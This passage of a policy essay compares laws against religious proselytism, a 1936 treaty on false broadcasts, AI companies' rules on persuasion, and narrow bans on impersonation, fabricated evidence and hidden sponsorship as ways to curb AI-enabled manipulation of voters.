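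Minos Kokkinakis was a Jehovah's Witness whom the Greek authorities had arrested more than sixty times. In 1986 he and his wife visited a neighbour, the wife of a cantor at the local Orthodox church, and talked to her about religion. The cantor called the police, and a court sentenced Kokkinakis to prison.

In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion by convicting him of proselytism. The judges distinguished bearing witness to a faith from "improper proselytism", which could include offering material advantages to win converts or putting improper pressure on people in distress. They objected that the Greek courts had repeated the law's wording without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong, but they did not reject the law itself.

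Five years later, in *Larissis v. Greece*, the court accepted the punishment of air force officers for trying to convert men under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians. A junior airman can't easily walk away from a superior, and a court can establish who outranks whom without judging anyone's theology. The same reasoning could support a rule against employers or doctors using AI to press their values on people who depend on them.

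Several Indian states prohibit conversion by force, fraud or "allurement". The Supreme Court upheld two of the older laws in 1977, ruling that the right to propagate a religion does not include a right to convert another person. Uttar Pradesh's 2021 law defines allurement to include gifts, free education at a reputed religious school, a better lifestyle and "divine displeasure". A preacher who warns of God's anger could fall under that definition. The law also puts the burden of proof on the accused and requires people to notify officials before they convert.

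Uttar Pradesh's anti-conversion law exempts people who return to their immediate previous religion. The exemption is worded neutrally, but it mostly helps Hindu organisations that try to win back people who converted to Christianity or Islam. In 2024 the state allowed anyone to file a complaint, whether or not they knew the convert. In October 2025 India's Supreme Court threw out several cases in the state over alleged mass conversions to Christianity, after the accused had spent years fighting the charges. The court found the evidence unbelievable and warned against turning criminal law into "a tool of harassment of innocent persons".

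Greece and Uttar Pradesh each banned methods of religious conversion that most people would call wrong, such as fraud and exploiting the needy. The authorities then used the bans mainly against religious minorities. A movement with unpopular values should expect a broad ban on manipulation to be used against it, even if it argues honestly.

### A treaty against false broadcasts

National laws do little against foreign manipulators. In 1936, members of the League of Nations signed a convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace. They agreed to prohibit broadcasts that incited people abroad to war or disorder, and to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false.

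Violations were easy to detect because anyone with a radio could listen. But Germany, Italy and Japan did not join, and only arbitration or an international court could enforce the treaty. When the Soviet Union signed, it declared that it kept any right it had to answer improper broadcasts with reciprocal measures. The year after the signing, Loewenstein wrote that apparently nothing could be done about propaganda from foreign transmitters.

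A similar treaty on AI would have to cover private conversations that no foreign government can hear. It could more easily cover what states can observe, such as fake accounts that platforms trace to a government.

### Rules that AI companies set

AI companies can watch how people use their models, so they could detect manipulation that no public authority would see. Their rules have moved in different directions. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which guides its decisions about releasing powerful models. It planned to address persuasion instead through rules on model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

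That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would likely cause severe harm. EU law also requires the makers of the most advanced models to address the risk of harmful manipulation, whatever their own frameworks contain.

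OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy banned customers from political campaigning and lobbying altogether. Anthropic had relaxed a similar rule a few weeks earlier to let customers produce some political content, but not deceive people or target voters. A complete ban is easier to apply, but an honest campaign that obeys it gives up AI's persuasive advantage. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for honest advocates, but someone at the company has to decide which messages are deceptive.

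A campaign that dislikes one company's rules can use another's model, and models differ greatly in how readily they produce falsehoods. It can also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, free and open-source systems are not exempt from the EU's ban. But when a model runs on a user's own computer, no company sees the conversations, and the user can train the safeguards away. Company rules therefore restrain careful groups more than determined manipulators.

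The companies also have their own interests. The guidelines expect them to act against manipulative uses of their systems, without monitoring everything their customers do. A company that wanted a particular future could still enforce its policy more strictly against campaigns it opposed than against those it supported, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

### Who decides what manipulation is?

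The chief objection to any broad ban is that whoever defines manipulation can use the definition to silence rivals. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative AI output as output that changes people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse. The definition is sensible for research, but El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body, and a prosecutor could find a similar mix in almost any campaign.

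Biased enforcement can remove the deterrent entirely. Suppose a government punishes one in ten opposing groups, whether or not they have manipulated anyone, and never punishes its allies. The ban then weakens the government's opponents but gives neither side a reason to be honest, because honesty doesn't change a group's chance of being punished.

Narrower bans leave less to the enforcer's opinion. A law could prohibit impersonation, fabricated evidence and hidden sponsorship. A judge can enforce these rules by settling questions such as whether a patient exists, who made a recording and who paid for a letter, without taking a view on future generations. The letters about invented patients could break all three rules.

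Parts of such a law already exist. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell people that they are not human and deepfakes to carry labels. These rules will probably not make them much less persuasive, because labels had little effect in experiments. But a rival can no longer lawfully pass off a chatbot as a human volunteer to avoid the backlash that campaigns face when they disclose using one.

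An American case shows that even a clear impersonation can be hard to punish. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising the source of the calls, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

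In the United States, rules on sponsorship are more likely to survive a legal challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court let companies spend freely on political advocacy but upheld, by eight votes to one, the requirement to disclose who pays for certain advertisements. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. People with unpopular values may need anonymity, so a disclosure rule should probably apply only above some level of spending. Even a narrow rule can restrict honest campaigns as well as manipulative ones. Both lost an outlet in the EU in 2025, when Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising there rather than comply with new transparency requirements.

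A ban on fabricated evidence would need an exception for satire and obvious fiction, such as Kohls's parody or the advertisement about the Tooth Fairy. The ban would apply only when someone presents an invented person, document or recording as real. The one-sentence leaflet and the granddaughter message would stay legal.

In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that still promoted false theories but didn't invent evidence retained 64% of its power to promote them. By a rough calculation, if the same were true in the worked example, a manipulator limited to true but misleading statements would take 6.4 points instead of 10, and its net gain would fall from 5 points to 1.4. The penalty for fabrication would only have to outweigh the 3.6-point difference, so 36 points would be enough if enforcers caught one case in ten.

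Misleading voters with true statements would still leave the manipulator slightly ahead. But if voters had also read a warning like the one that cut AI's influence by 48%, the manipulator would gain about 3.3 points, less than the 5 it needs to break even. Nobody has tested the two measures together, and the figures come from different experiments.
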